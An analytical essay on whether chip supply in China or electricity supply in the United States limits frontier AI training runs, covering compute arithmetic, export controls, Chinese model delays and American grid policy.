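# Chips in China, power in America: what limits frontier AI training in each country

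## What limits a training run, and how the limit can differ by country

Companies make large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, through training runs, which are very long calculations spread across many thousands of specialised chips. A model's capability depends heavily on the size of its training run. Frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of their time, are mostly American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba and several smaller firms).

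Chinese and American developers face different shortages. Since 2022 the American government has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. American developers can order the best chips on the market, but grid connections are scarce enough that many companies now build gas-fired power plants next to their data centers. People who follow the industry disagree about which shortage matters more, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use the word "limit" loosely.

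### What a training run uses up

A model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly feed it text, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the parameters slightly. Researchers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and call the total the training compute.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI gives a figure of about 5×10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that many operations, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. According to the same overview, the compute used to train frontier models grows around fivefold a year, so such figures soon go out of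 date.

To finish a training run in months, a developer needs many chips, each with fast memory beside it. The chips also need a network to exchange partial results constantly, because no single chip holds the whole job. Epoch AI notes in its study of the Chinese chip designer Huawei that frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale the chips' arithmetic units sit idle part of the time, waiting for data.

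A training run also needs a building that can power and cool its chips. A standard rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips is a little over two meters tall, and its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what an ordinary data center rack uses. Fans can't remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates attached to the equipment. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about one gigawatt, which is the average electricity use of the city of Seattle. Epoch AI estimates that the site will cost $32 billion for construction and computing equipment and take around two years to build. Construction can go faster, as when xAI brought a smaller, 140-megawatt site online in 122 days.

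Money could in principle be the scarcest input. Epoch AI (2025) puts the typical capital cost of a gigawatt of data center at $29 billion, which few companies can raise, though those at the frontier apparently can. In an August 2026 case study listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Campbell Hutcheson examines how much capacity Anthropic has secured and argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. The study covers one American company in a market where capital is easy to raise, so it doesn't show whether a Chinese start-up could raise enough. Still, it explains why most of the argument about the two countries concerns chips and electricity.

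A developer also cannot put all its compute into one training run. Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. At OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs used less than a quarter of research and development compute. Developers also need chips to serve customers.

### The compute formula and the power cap

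The size of a run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, with a peak of roughly 2×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that developers now use widely in training. A hundred thousand of them have a combined peak of 2×10^20 operations per second. If utilisation is 30% (an assumption, not a figure from xAI), the cluster performs 6×10^19 useful operations per second, and 5×10^26 operations take about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days.

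Because the four quantities multiply, a developer with half the chips could get the same compute by running twice as long or doubling its utilisation, but both options are limited. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, and it tends to fall as a cluster grows and the chips spend more time communicating. Extending a run from 96 days to 192 delays the model by three months, and the frontier moves every few months. Peak speed depends on which chips a company can buy, and it has risen by only about 1.6 times a year since 2015. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the remaining factor of three has to come mostly from more chips. Epoch AI projects that two more years on trend would take the largest run from Grok 4's 100,000 H100s to the equivalent of 2.5 million, or somewhat fewer if runs get longer.

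All of those chips need electricity, which puts a ceiling on how many can run at once:

number of chips ≤ available power ÷ power per chip, including cooling

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the draw of a single chip at around 1,000 watts under full load. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, network and cooling also need power. That makes roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, so one gigawatt runs about 500,000 chips. The newest chips draw more than 1,000 watts, so a gigawatt runs fewer of those. Chips beyond the number that the available power can run "just sit in warehouses", in Epoch AI's words.

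The size of a developer's largest training run is set by the number of chips it can get or the number it can power, whichever is smaller. The input that limits the smaller number is called the binding constraint, and more of any other input would not make a larger run possible.

### Two invented developers

Suppose two developers use identical chips that draw 2 kilowatts each. Developer A has 100,000 chips and one gigawatt of power, enough to run 500,000. Developer B can buy 500,000 chips but has only 0.4 gigawatts, enough to run 200,000. The table shows what happens when each gets either another gigawatt or another 100,000 chips.

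| Case | Chips available | Chips it can power | Chips in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 100,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| A with 1 GW more | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| A with 100,000 more chips | 200,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| B at the start | 500,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| B with 1 GW more | 500,000 | 700,000 | 500,000 |
| B with 100,000 more chips | 600,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

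Country A could double its training run with 100,000 more chips, but an extra gigawatt would not enlarge it at all. Country B is short of power, so more chips would not help, while an extra gigawatt would make its run two and a half times as large. B would need only 0.6 of that gigawatt to power all 500,000 of its chips, after which it would be short of chips too. Binding constraints often shift like this, which is one reason confident claims about a single bottleneck tend not to stay true for long.

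A is a caricature of a Chinese developer, and B of an American one. B is short of power and A is not, but B's run is still twice the size of A's. At H100 speeds, with 30% utilisation over 100 days, A gets about 5×10^26 operations and B about 10^27. A company's binding constraint determines what would help it grow, which people often confuse with whether the company is behind.

The example also concerns companies, while much of the public argument is about countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records and estimates of Chinese production, finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas argues for looking instead at whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one developer to match an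 American run. Harithas thought it could do so with 100,000 chips, and possibly with several hundred thousand, but expected the approach to fail in the long run, once a single model takes millions. The point about concentration seems right, but chips that go to one national champion are unavailable to other Chinese companies for their own research and customers.

National totals are also a poor guide to whether electricity will limit a training run. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need up to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, which is about 5% of average American power generation and 2.5% of China's, so neither country is about to run out. The power in the formula is what a developer can draw by the time the chips arrive, at a site with a working grid connection or its own plant. Ostrovsky points out that the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, and that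 on current trends a frontier run could need 10 by the end of the decade. Developers would then have to spread one run over several data centers and link them by fiber-optic cable.

### What a chip is made of, and how to compare chips

The example treated all chips as equal, but real chips differ a great deal. An AI chip is an assembly of several pieces of silicon. The processor die (or logic die) does the arithmetic. Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), surround it. The memory holds the model's parameters and feeds them to the processor, which sits idle if the memory is too slow.

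The processor and memory sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon, whose dense copper wiring provides the thousands of tiny connections between them. Joining these parts into one working chip is called advanced packaging. It matters because manufacturers can't make a single die larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers get past that limit by putting several dies into one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM.

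Each part has only a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor dies for nearly all leading AI chips and assembles the final package. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM, the most expensive component. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, which in late 2025 was probably HBM production for both American and Chinese chip designers.

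Analysts convert chips of different makes into H100-equivalents (H100e) so that they can add them up. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

The H100e unit is convenient, but it covers only the first two terms of the compute formula. It ignores memory, networking and software, all of which affect utilisation. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and expects Huawei's chips in particular to perform worse in use than their H100e rating suggests. The error can be large. When Epoch AI built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit compute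 alone. That index measures capacity to run models, not train them, so the size of the discrepancy does not carry over directly to training.

H100e also doesn't account for electricity use, which matters for the power cap. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020. A company with less efficient chips can therefore reach its power cap at a much smaller training run.

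American export controls now cover finished chips, HBM and chipmaking tools. The first broad rules, in October 2022, restricted advanced chips and the tools for making them. A year later the government added chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first thresholds, according to the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). HBM followed on December 2, 2024, in a package that also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). In January 2026 the government loosened the controls by moving sales of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case licensing, the law firm Pillsbury notes. It has also tightened them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*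 (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, that restricts the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies.

Some analysts conclude that the number of good chips China can get will be decisive. Others think America's limited electricity supply is the more serious constraint, since chips are of little use without power. A third group doubts that raw compute matters so much, because skilled engineers can get a better model out of the same number of operations.

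## The case that chips matter most and China is short of them

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. A week later, in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations called *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argued that this was a serious mistake. McGuire thinks China matches or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. In McGuire's view, the American lead "rests on one foundation", access to advanced computing power, and selling China good chips would give that advantage away.

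Feith (2026) made the same argument in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate banking committee in June. Feith said that compute is probably "the decisive factor" in the competition and China's "principal chokepoint". McGuire and Feith both favor strict export controls, so they are arguing as advocates. Blablová and Rahman (2025) had already reached a similar view of the hardware in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, written for Epoch AI, but did not argue for any policy. They were responding to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said that China was "right behind us".

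### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. A model's capability depends on compute, and frontier models need more of it every year.
2. Compute depends on having a great many good chips.
3. China makes few good chips, and export controls limit how many it can import.
4. Chinese demand for compute is growing faster than supply.
5. So the shortage will get worse.

For the first step, McGuire points out that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. This step is probably the weakest part of the case, because the figure shows how much compute leading companies chose to use and doesn't rule out that good engineers could train a similar model with much less.

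The evidence on chips is stronger. McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap would grow to seventeen times by late 2027. Huawei's planned chips for 2026 had less processing power than the Ascend 910C it already sold. Blablová and Rahman, writing two months before Huawei published its plans, found that the gap had shrunk by their measure from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold.

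But they did not expect better designs to solve the production problem. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and McGuire thinks this is why SMIC, the manufacturer Huawei relies on, is stuck with a process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. According to figures that Blablová and Rahman cite, fewer than half of the chips SMIC makes with this process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even on assumptions generous to Huawei.

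Software makes the problem worse. Nvidia has refined its programming tools for more than fifteen years, while developers complain that Huawei's are buggy and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware for over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in their data from 2017 to 2024.

Imports therefore matter a great deal. In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, most of them weakened to comply with export rules, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. McGuire calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce until 2028 or 2029.

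But as of April 2026 China had not received a single H200. Feith attributes this partly to strict American licensing and partly to resistance from the Chinese government, which had earlier refused a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. McGuire thinks the H20 refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Feith suggests that China may be turning chips away because officials want to force Chinese developers to use Huawei's, or because some buyers are waiting for Nvidia's better Blackwell chips or already have them by other routes. A government that wants self-sufficiency might well accept a shortage for a few years, so its refusal is weak evidence about how many chips its companies need.

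The other routes are a bigger problem for the argument. Feith's testimony cites an estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power. It also describes an apparent loophole, opened in May 2025, that let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia buy servers full of Blackwells. Feith complains, too, that Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad. Feith takes the smuggling as a sign that the controls are "biting". It does show that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can legally get, but it also makes the shortage smaller than the rules alone would suggest.

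In the fourth step, McGuire says that Chinese production is growing linearly while demand grows exponentially. That isn't quite right, even on McGuire's own numbers. In the most generous scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, a fivefold increase. The conclusion still holds, because a training run that grows 4.2-fold a year becomes almost eighteen times as large over those two years.

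Blablová and Rahman concluded that China would be at a substantial disadvantage in scaling up AI for at least the rest of the decade, unless export controls eroded or China solved several hard technical problems in record time. They also expected Chinese developers to keep training with Western chips whenever they could get them. That expectation has held up well so far. The leading Chinese start-up Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in overseas data centers were decisive in developing it. But Z.ai has partly switched on a data center of its own that runs on Chinese chips.

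### Training a model and serving its users

When a company says it is short of compute, it may mean that it cannot gather enough chips for a larger training run, or that it cannot keep up with requests from users of its finished models, work the industry calls inference or serving. Only the first kind of shortage limits the size of the largest training run.

A company can serve users from many small groups of chips in different places, but the chips in a training run have to work closely together. Blablová and Rahman note that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for serving and keep their Nvidia chips for training. A company that splits its chips this way could turn customers away while its training cluster ran normally.

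A chip that is serving users can't train a model at the same time, so heavy demand from users can shrink the next training run. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which could in theory perform about 10^28 operations a year. If one developer had all of them and reached 30% utilisation (an optimistic assumption for Huawei chips), a 100-day run would perform about 8×10^26 operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But Blablová and Rahman thought the chips would probably not be enough to create a leading model, because dozens of developers share them, much of the capacity goes to serving users, and large Huawei clusters have had poor utilisation. On these numbers, how China divides its chips limits its largest training run at least as much as how many chips it has.

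### What Chinese developers say about compute

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, made the case most clearly at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which draws on reporting by the South China Morning Post, Lin said that American developers had between ten and a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into next-generation research, while Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which already took up most of their compute. His account is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of compute for serving users and, as a result, for research.

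McGuire reports that DeepSeek has also repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. In a technical paper about a new model, that is more likely to refer to training than to serving customers, although McGuire paraphrases the paper and doesn't quote it.

Other speakers at the summit supported the chip argument less than its proponents sometimes suggest. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, but his reason was that public comparisons miss the many models American companies keep unreleased. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. Yao agreed that China needed better chipmaking, but said its researchers still lacked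 "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". More chips would not directly supply that spirit, though researchers with spare compute can presumably take more risks.

Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late and that development would slow. Alibaba said the same month that growth in its cloud business would slow and not return to its earlier pace until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports both announcements and the view of Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, that American chip controls are delaying Chinese models. Alibaba's forecast mostly concerns capacity to sell to customers rather than model development.

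The shortage is very likely real. Companies that compete with one another have been saying much the same thing about it for a year, and some of their statements, such as Alibaba's forecast, are bad for business. Executives do have reasons to complain about chips, since a shortage caused by a foreign government is a convenient explanation for being behind, and complaining may bring subsidies. It is harder to tell from their speeches how much the shortage shrinks their largest training runs.

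### The Kimi K3 subscription pause, July 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat the American models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks. On Sunday, July 19, days after the release, Moonshot announced that demand over 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity and that it had stopped taking new subscriptions. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit new ones in batches as it added chips. Many users also found K3 slower than the best American models.

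This episode is evidence only about serving models, though people often cite it as proof that export controls hold back Chinese AI more generally. Moonshot had already trained K3 to compete with leading American models before it ran short of capacity. Sudden success can also overwhelm a company that can buy any chip it wants, because no company keeps enough idle servers for demand that may never come. The controls probably made it harder for Moonshot to add capacity quickly, but the pause alone can't show by how much.

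Z.ai's experience suggests that a lack of money was sometimes one cause of the chip shortage, at least for smaller developers. *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* (Li, 2026) reports that new financing eased a compute bottleneck the company had earlier in 2026. In September, Z.ai raised its year-end target for annual recurring revenue by 25%, to $3 billion. If raising money eased the shortage, then chips were available at some price. McGuire notes that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, but attributes the gap to a lack of chips for the Chinese companies to buy.

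### The delayed models of November 2026

The best evidence about training came four months later, on November 26, 2026, when Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule and that Moonshot feared much longer gaps between its models. Reuters cited unnamed people familiar with the companies, and The Business Times carried the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

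Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, that month. One source partly blamed the delay on American companies' defenses against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Z.ai still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but new American rules on overseas computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

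Those rules took effect on November 19, so they can hardly explain why a model due that month was already late. That earlier delay is evidence about distillation more than chips. Only the possible further delay into 2027 supports the chip argument, and it is one anonymous person's forecast.

Moonshot's case is stronger. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expected that interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, which would put Kimi K4 at around mid-2027. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot rents chips abroad specifically to train its models, so the expected delay reflects a loss of chips for training, not for serving subscribers. The delay also fits the compute formula, in which fewer chips mean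 a longer training run.

The new rules are strict enough to make that plausible. They require a license once an overseas data center supplies Chinese companies with computing power equal to about 750 H100s, less than 1% of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Moonshot has already canceled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

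A doubled interval is the worst case, though. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) explains that the rules require licenses for rentals but do not ban them outright, and that operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Whether the interval doubles will only become clear during 2027.

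The News International reports that DeepSeek researchers privately estimated in October that they trailed the best American models by three to six months, and that the gap could grow to nine. The researchers based the nine-month figure on losing all access to distillation, and it does not include the loss of any chips. The figure has since appeared in arguments about chips, including Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which puts it in a headline that lists export controls first among the causes.

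## The case that electricity matters most and America is short of it

McGuire grants that China is strong in electricity but thinks chips will decide the competition anyway. OpenAI, Elon Musk and much of the Trump administration are far more worried about electricity. In their view, American developers can already buy the best chips, so their growth depends on how quickly they can get power, and China adds power plants several times faster than America.

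### OpenAI and the "electron gap"

The phrase "electron gap" appears in OpenAI's September 2025 policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny*. OpenAI pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. That is about a third of all the capacity in the United States. China also had 33 nuclear reactors under construction, while the United States had none.

A month later Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane compared the 429 GW of capacity China added in 2024 with 51 GW in the United States, and asked for a US target of 100 GW a year. "Electrons are the new oil," OpenAI wrote in *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), its public summary of the letter.

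The comparison overstates the gap because it counts capacity, which is the most a plant can produce. Much of what China builds is wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their capacity. Chinese wind and solar capacity grew by 773 GW in the three years to 2024, according to figures in a report on the letter by the trade publication Utility Dive. But China also generates much more electricity than America, 2.4 times as much in 2025 according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026).

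OpenAI's target of 100 GW a year is also much more than AI alone would require. It is over three times the 30 GW that Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need by late 2027. Lehane acknowledged that the 100 GW would also have to cover ordinary growth in demand and replace retiring plants.

OpenAI also asked for faster permits under clean air and water laws, loans for transmission lines, and quicker connections for data centers that can cut their consumption when the grid is strained. In September it had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government prioritize orders it considers vital to national defense. AI projects would then get gas turbines and transformers sooner.

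Other requests had little to do with electricity. OpenAI asked for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. Lehane wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for semiconductor factories to AI servers and data centers. He also suggested shielding companies from state AI safety laws if they cooperated with the federal government's AI testing center, and proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centers for government use.

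OpenAI stood to gain a lot from all this. It had committed to 10 GW of data centers at a cost of $500 billion under its Stargate program, and a tax credit for data centers would have made them cheaper. It also designs its data centers to cut their power use on request, so they would have qualified for the quicker connections. In return, OpenAI offered to take training runs offline at short notice when the grid needed the power.

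### What changed in Washington

The worry about Chinese electricity had reached the government before OpenAI's letter. Yew and Wen report that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Congress in 2025 that America needed energy "in all forms" to beat China in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, says American energy capacity has "stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out ...", and recommends faster permits and a stronger grid.

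The same day, Trump signed an executive order that went further. It directed agencies to speed up permits and offer loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* (2025). Data centers qualified if they needed more than 100 megawatts of new power, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The American Public Power Association notes that agencies also had ten days to list existing exemptions from environmental review that might cover such projects.

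James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Plautz and Marshall (2025) that he doubted exemptions would be a "silver bullet", because opponents could still challenge a project in court. Their article, *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*, also describes Trump's promise that day to build as much new capacity as China within the year, which would have taken an eightfold increase on 2024 figures.

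Other federal decisions that month reduced supply. One was a tax law that cut support for wind and solar. Together with batteries, they had made up more than 80% of new American generation in 2024. BloombergNEF forecast that the law would mean 117 GW less new wind, solar and storage through 2030, which is more than OpenAI's proposed target for one year. The Energy Department also canceled a conditional loan for the Grain Belt Express, one of the country's largest planned transmission lines. "They're creating scarcity," said Harry Godfrey of Advanced Energy United, an industry group.

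On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, that large users such as data centers must be able to connect to the grid "in a timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory manner". The Foundation for American Innovation's *American Gigawatts* quotes the instruction, and Lehane welcomed it in the OpenAI letter four days later.

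On June 18, 2026, FERC gave the six regional grid operators it oversees 60 days to defend or rewrite their rules for large electricity users. It cited "leading the global race on artificial intelligence" as one of its reasons. It had already approved new procedures at one operator, the Southwest Power Pool, and in December 2025 had told another, PJM, to write rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant.

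The June orders did not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). But Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

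In November 2026, sixteen months after the Action Plan, most of the reform of grid connections still consisted of proposals. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, had planned to cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. On November 16 the major grid operators filed new proposals. PJM proposed studying requests from power plants and large users together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

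Trump also invoked the Defense Production Act in April 2026, for grid equipment and for coal, oil and gas. The grid equipment notice (Federal Register, 2026) cites foreign competition, long production times and too much reliance on imports. The Energy Department can now commit to buying equipment or help pay for factories, but it needs money to do either. Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity told Utility Dive that about $323 million remained for the year, which is roughly 1% of what a one-gigawatt data center costs. The necessary staff and funding had "not yet materialized", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*.

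The argument still circulates. The House Science Committee (2026) questioned Kratsios about the Action Plan in January. Musk has called electricity the main constraint on AI growth, and Yew and Wen quote his prediction that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. His company xAI builds some of the data centers that use the most electricity in the United States, so he has firsthand experience of the problem and would benefit from a solution.

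### Power as the main limit on AI progress

Maryam Cope made a more technical version of the argument in February 2026, in CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*. For decades, chipmakers could shrink transistors and run them at lower voltage, so computers became faster without using much more electricity. That stopped working in the mid-2000s, when lowering the voltage further made chips leak current and fail. AI developers now get more computation largely by running thousands of chips together for weeks, and their electricity use grows accordingly.

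Cope proposes a rule of thumb called Watt's Law, under which AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. In terms of computation, it comes to this:

useful operations per second = power used, in watts × useful operations per joule

This is true by definition, because a watt is one joule per second. Efficiency here covers the whole system, including utilisation. Cope concludes that "power supply, not silicon" now limits how quickly companies can deploy new computing capacity.

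The equation doesn't establish that, because it works equally well for a company that has too few chips and so uses less power than it could get. To show that power is the binding constraint, Cope would need evidence of American developers with chips they couldn't run. The brief cites Aurora, a government supercomputer that draws about 39 megawatts, which shows that large computers need a lot of electricity but not that anyone is short of it. It also quotes ASML, which told investors that energy use could "set a ceiling on training capability" if the industry failed to deal with cost and power. ASML has a commercial interest in that warning, because more efficient chips require its lithography machines.

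Cope is more careful about China than many people who make the electricity argument. Cope writes that *if* China develops plenty of its own AI chips, even inefficient ones, export controls would make Chinese AI more expensive without stopping it, and America's advantage would depend more on cheap power and fast construction. Cope still considers the controls essential, but as a way to gain time.

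The economist Andy Xie makes a different argument, that AI models are becoming interchangeable and companies will therefore compete on price, which depends on the supply and cost of electricity (Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*). OpenAI's September paper quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, making a similar point: "The cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy."

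That convergence is still some way off. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt data center running all year uses about $530 million of electricity. Epoch AI puts the cost of building one at $29 billion. Spread over five years, that is roughly ten times the cost of power. Xie's argument is also mainly about serving users, whereas the size of a training run depends more on how soon a company can get power than on how cheap that power is.

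### The Chinese state media version

Chinese state media have taken up the same argument. In September 2026 the newspaper Global Times published a report, *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), that compares the AI race to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Li argues that electricity is America's shortest stave and prevents it from making full use of its better chips and models. The barrel is a fair image of a binding constraint, but Li applies it only to America.

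Li attributes China's advantage to its unified national grid. By July 2026 China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry electricity over long distances from the windy and sunny west and north to the cities. Under its Eastern Data, Western Computing program, the government also encourages companies to put energy-intensive work such as model training near the cheap power. America's grid is fragmented, so its companies build private power plants beside their data centers. Li cites a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that American grid operators will serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 GW of connections that data centers have requested. This shortfall is less alarming than it sounds, because 1,000 GW is most of America's generating capacity.

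The report opens with Sugon 8000, a cluster in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, which Li uses as evidence that China has chips to run on its electricity. Li says the cluster's compact design needs a national grid and so works only in China. That is hard to believe, because America's regional grids are also many times larger than any data center.

*The Race to Power AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Andrey Pochelyntsev in the state magazine Beijing Review, is more measured. Pochelyntsev writes that even the most advanced chips "are useless without a reliable power supply", and that building and running a data center in western China costs 50–70% of what it does in the east. Pochelyntsev admits that coal provides about 70% of Chinese data centers' electricity.

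OpenAI and the Global Times both think China's government can build quickly because it plans centrally. OpenAI uses this point to support its request for help from the American government, while the Global Times uses it in praising the Chinese government.

### From more power to larger models

People often go straight from "China adds more power" to "China will train larger models". The full argument has several more steps:

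1. China adds much more generating capacity each year than the United States.
2. Enough of the new power reaches Chinese data centers.
3. American developers can get chips faster than they can get power to run them.
4. Chinese developers have enough chips to use the extra power.
5. So the largest Chinese training runs will overtake the largest American ones.

The weak point in this argument is that China may not have enough chips to use its electricity. Without them, China is like Developer A in the earlier example, which gained nothing from another gigawatt. When Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July, it described a shortage of GPUs, not electricity. Plentiful power lets a company run older, less efficient chips that a competitor short of power might retire, but the company still has to get those chips.

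The electricity argument therefore becomes stronger as China gets more chips. Someone who expects Huawei to catch up soon, or who wants Nvidia to sell freely to China, has more reason than McGuire to worry about Chinese power plants. If export controls hold and Huawei's output stays low, much of China's new electricity will be useless for training.

If American developers really are waiting for power, more power would let them train larger models, whether China adds 429 GW a year or none. That is enough to justify building a good deal of new power capacity.

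### Lobbying and the state of the grid

The comparison with China adds so little to the case for American power plants that it is reasonable to suspect it serves mainly as a lobbying device. OpenAI has used it to lobby. A race with China can justify almost anything that helps an American AI company, which may be why a letter about electricity included protection from state safety laws. Other groups have used the argument too. Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, published *America's Energy Bottleneck*, which quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells the chips for "AI factories", on how much energy they need.

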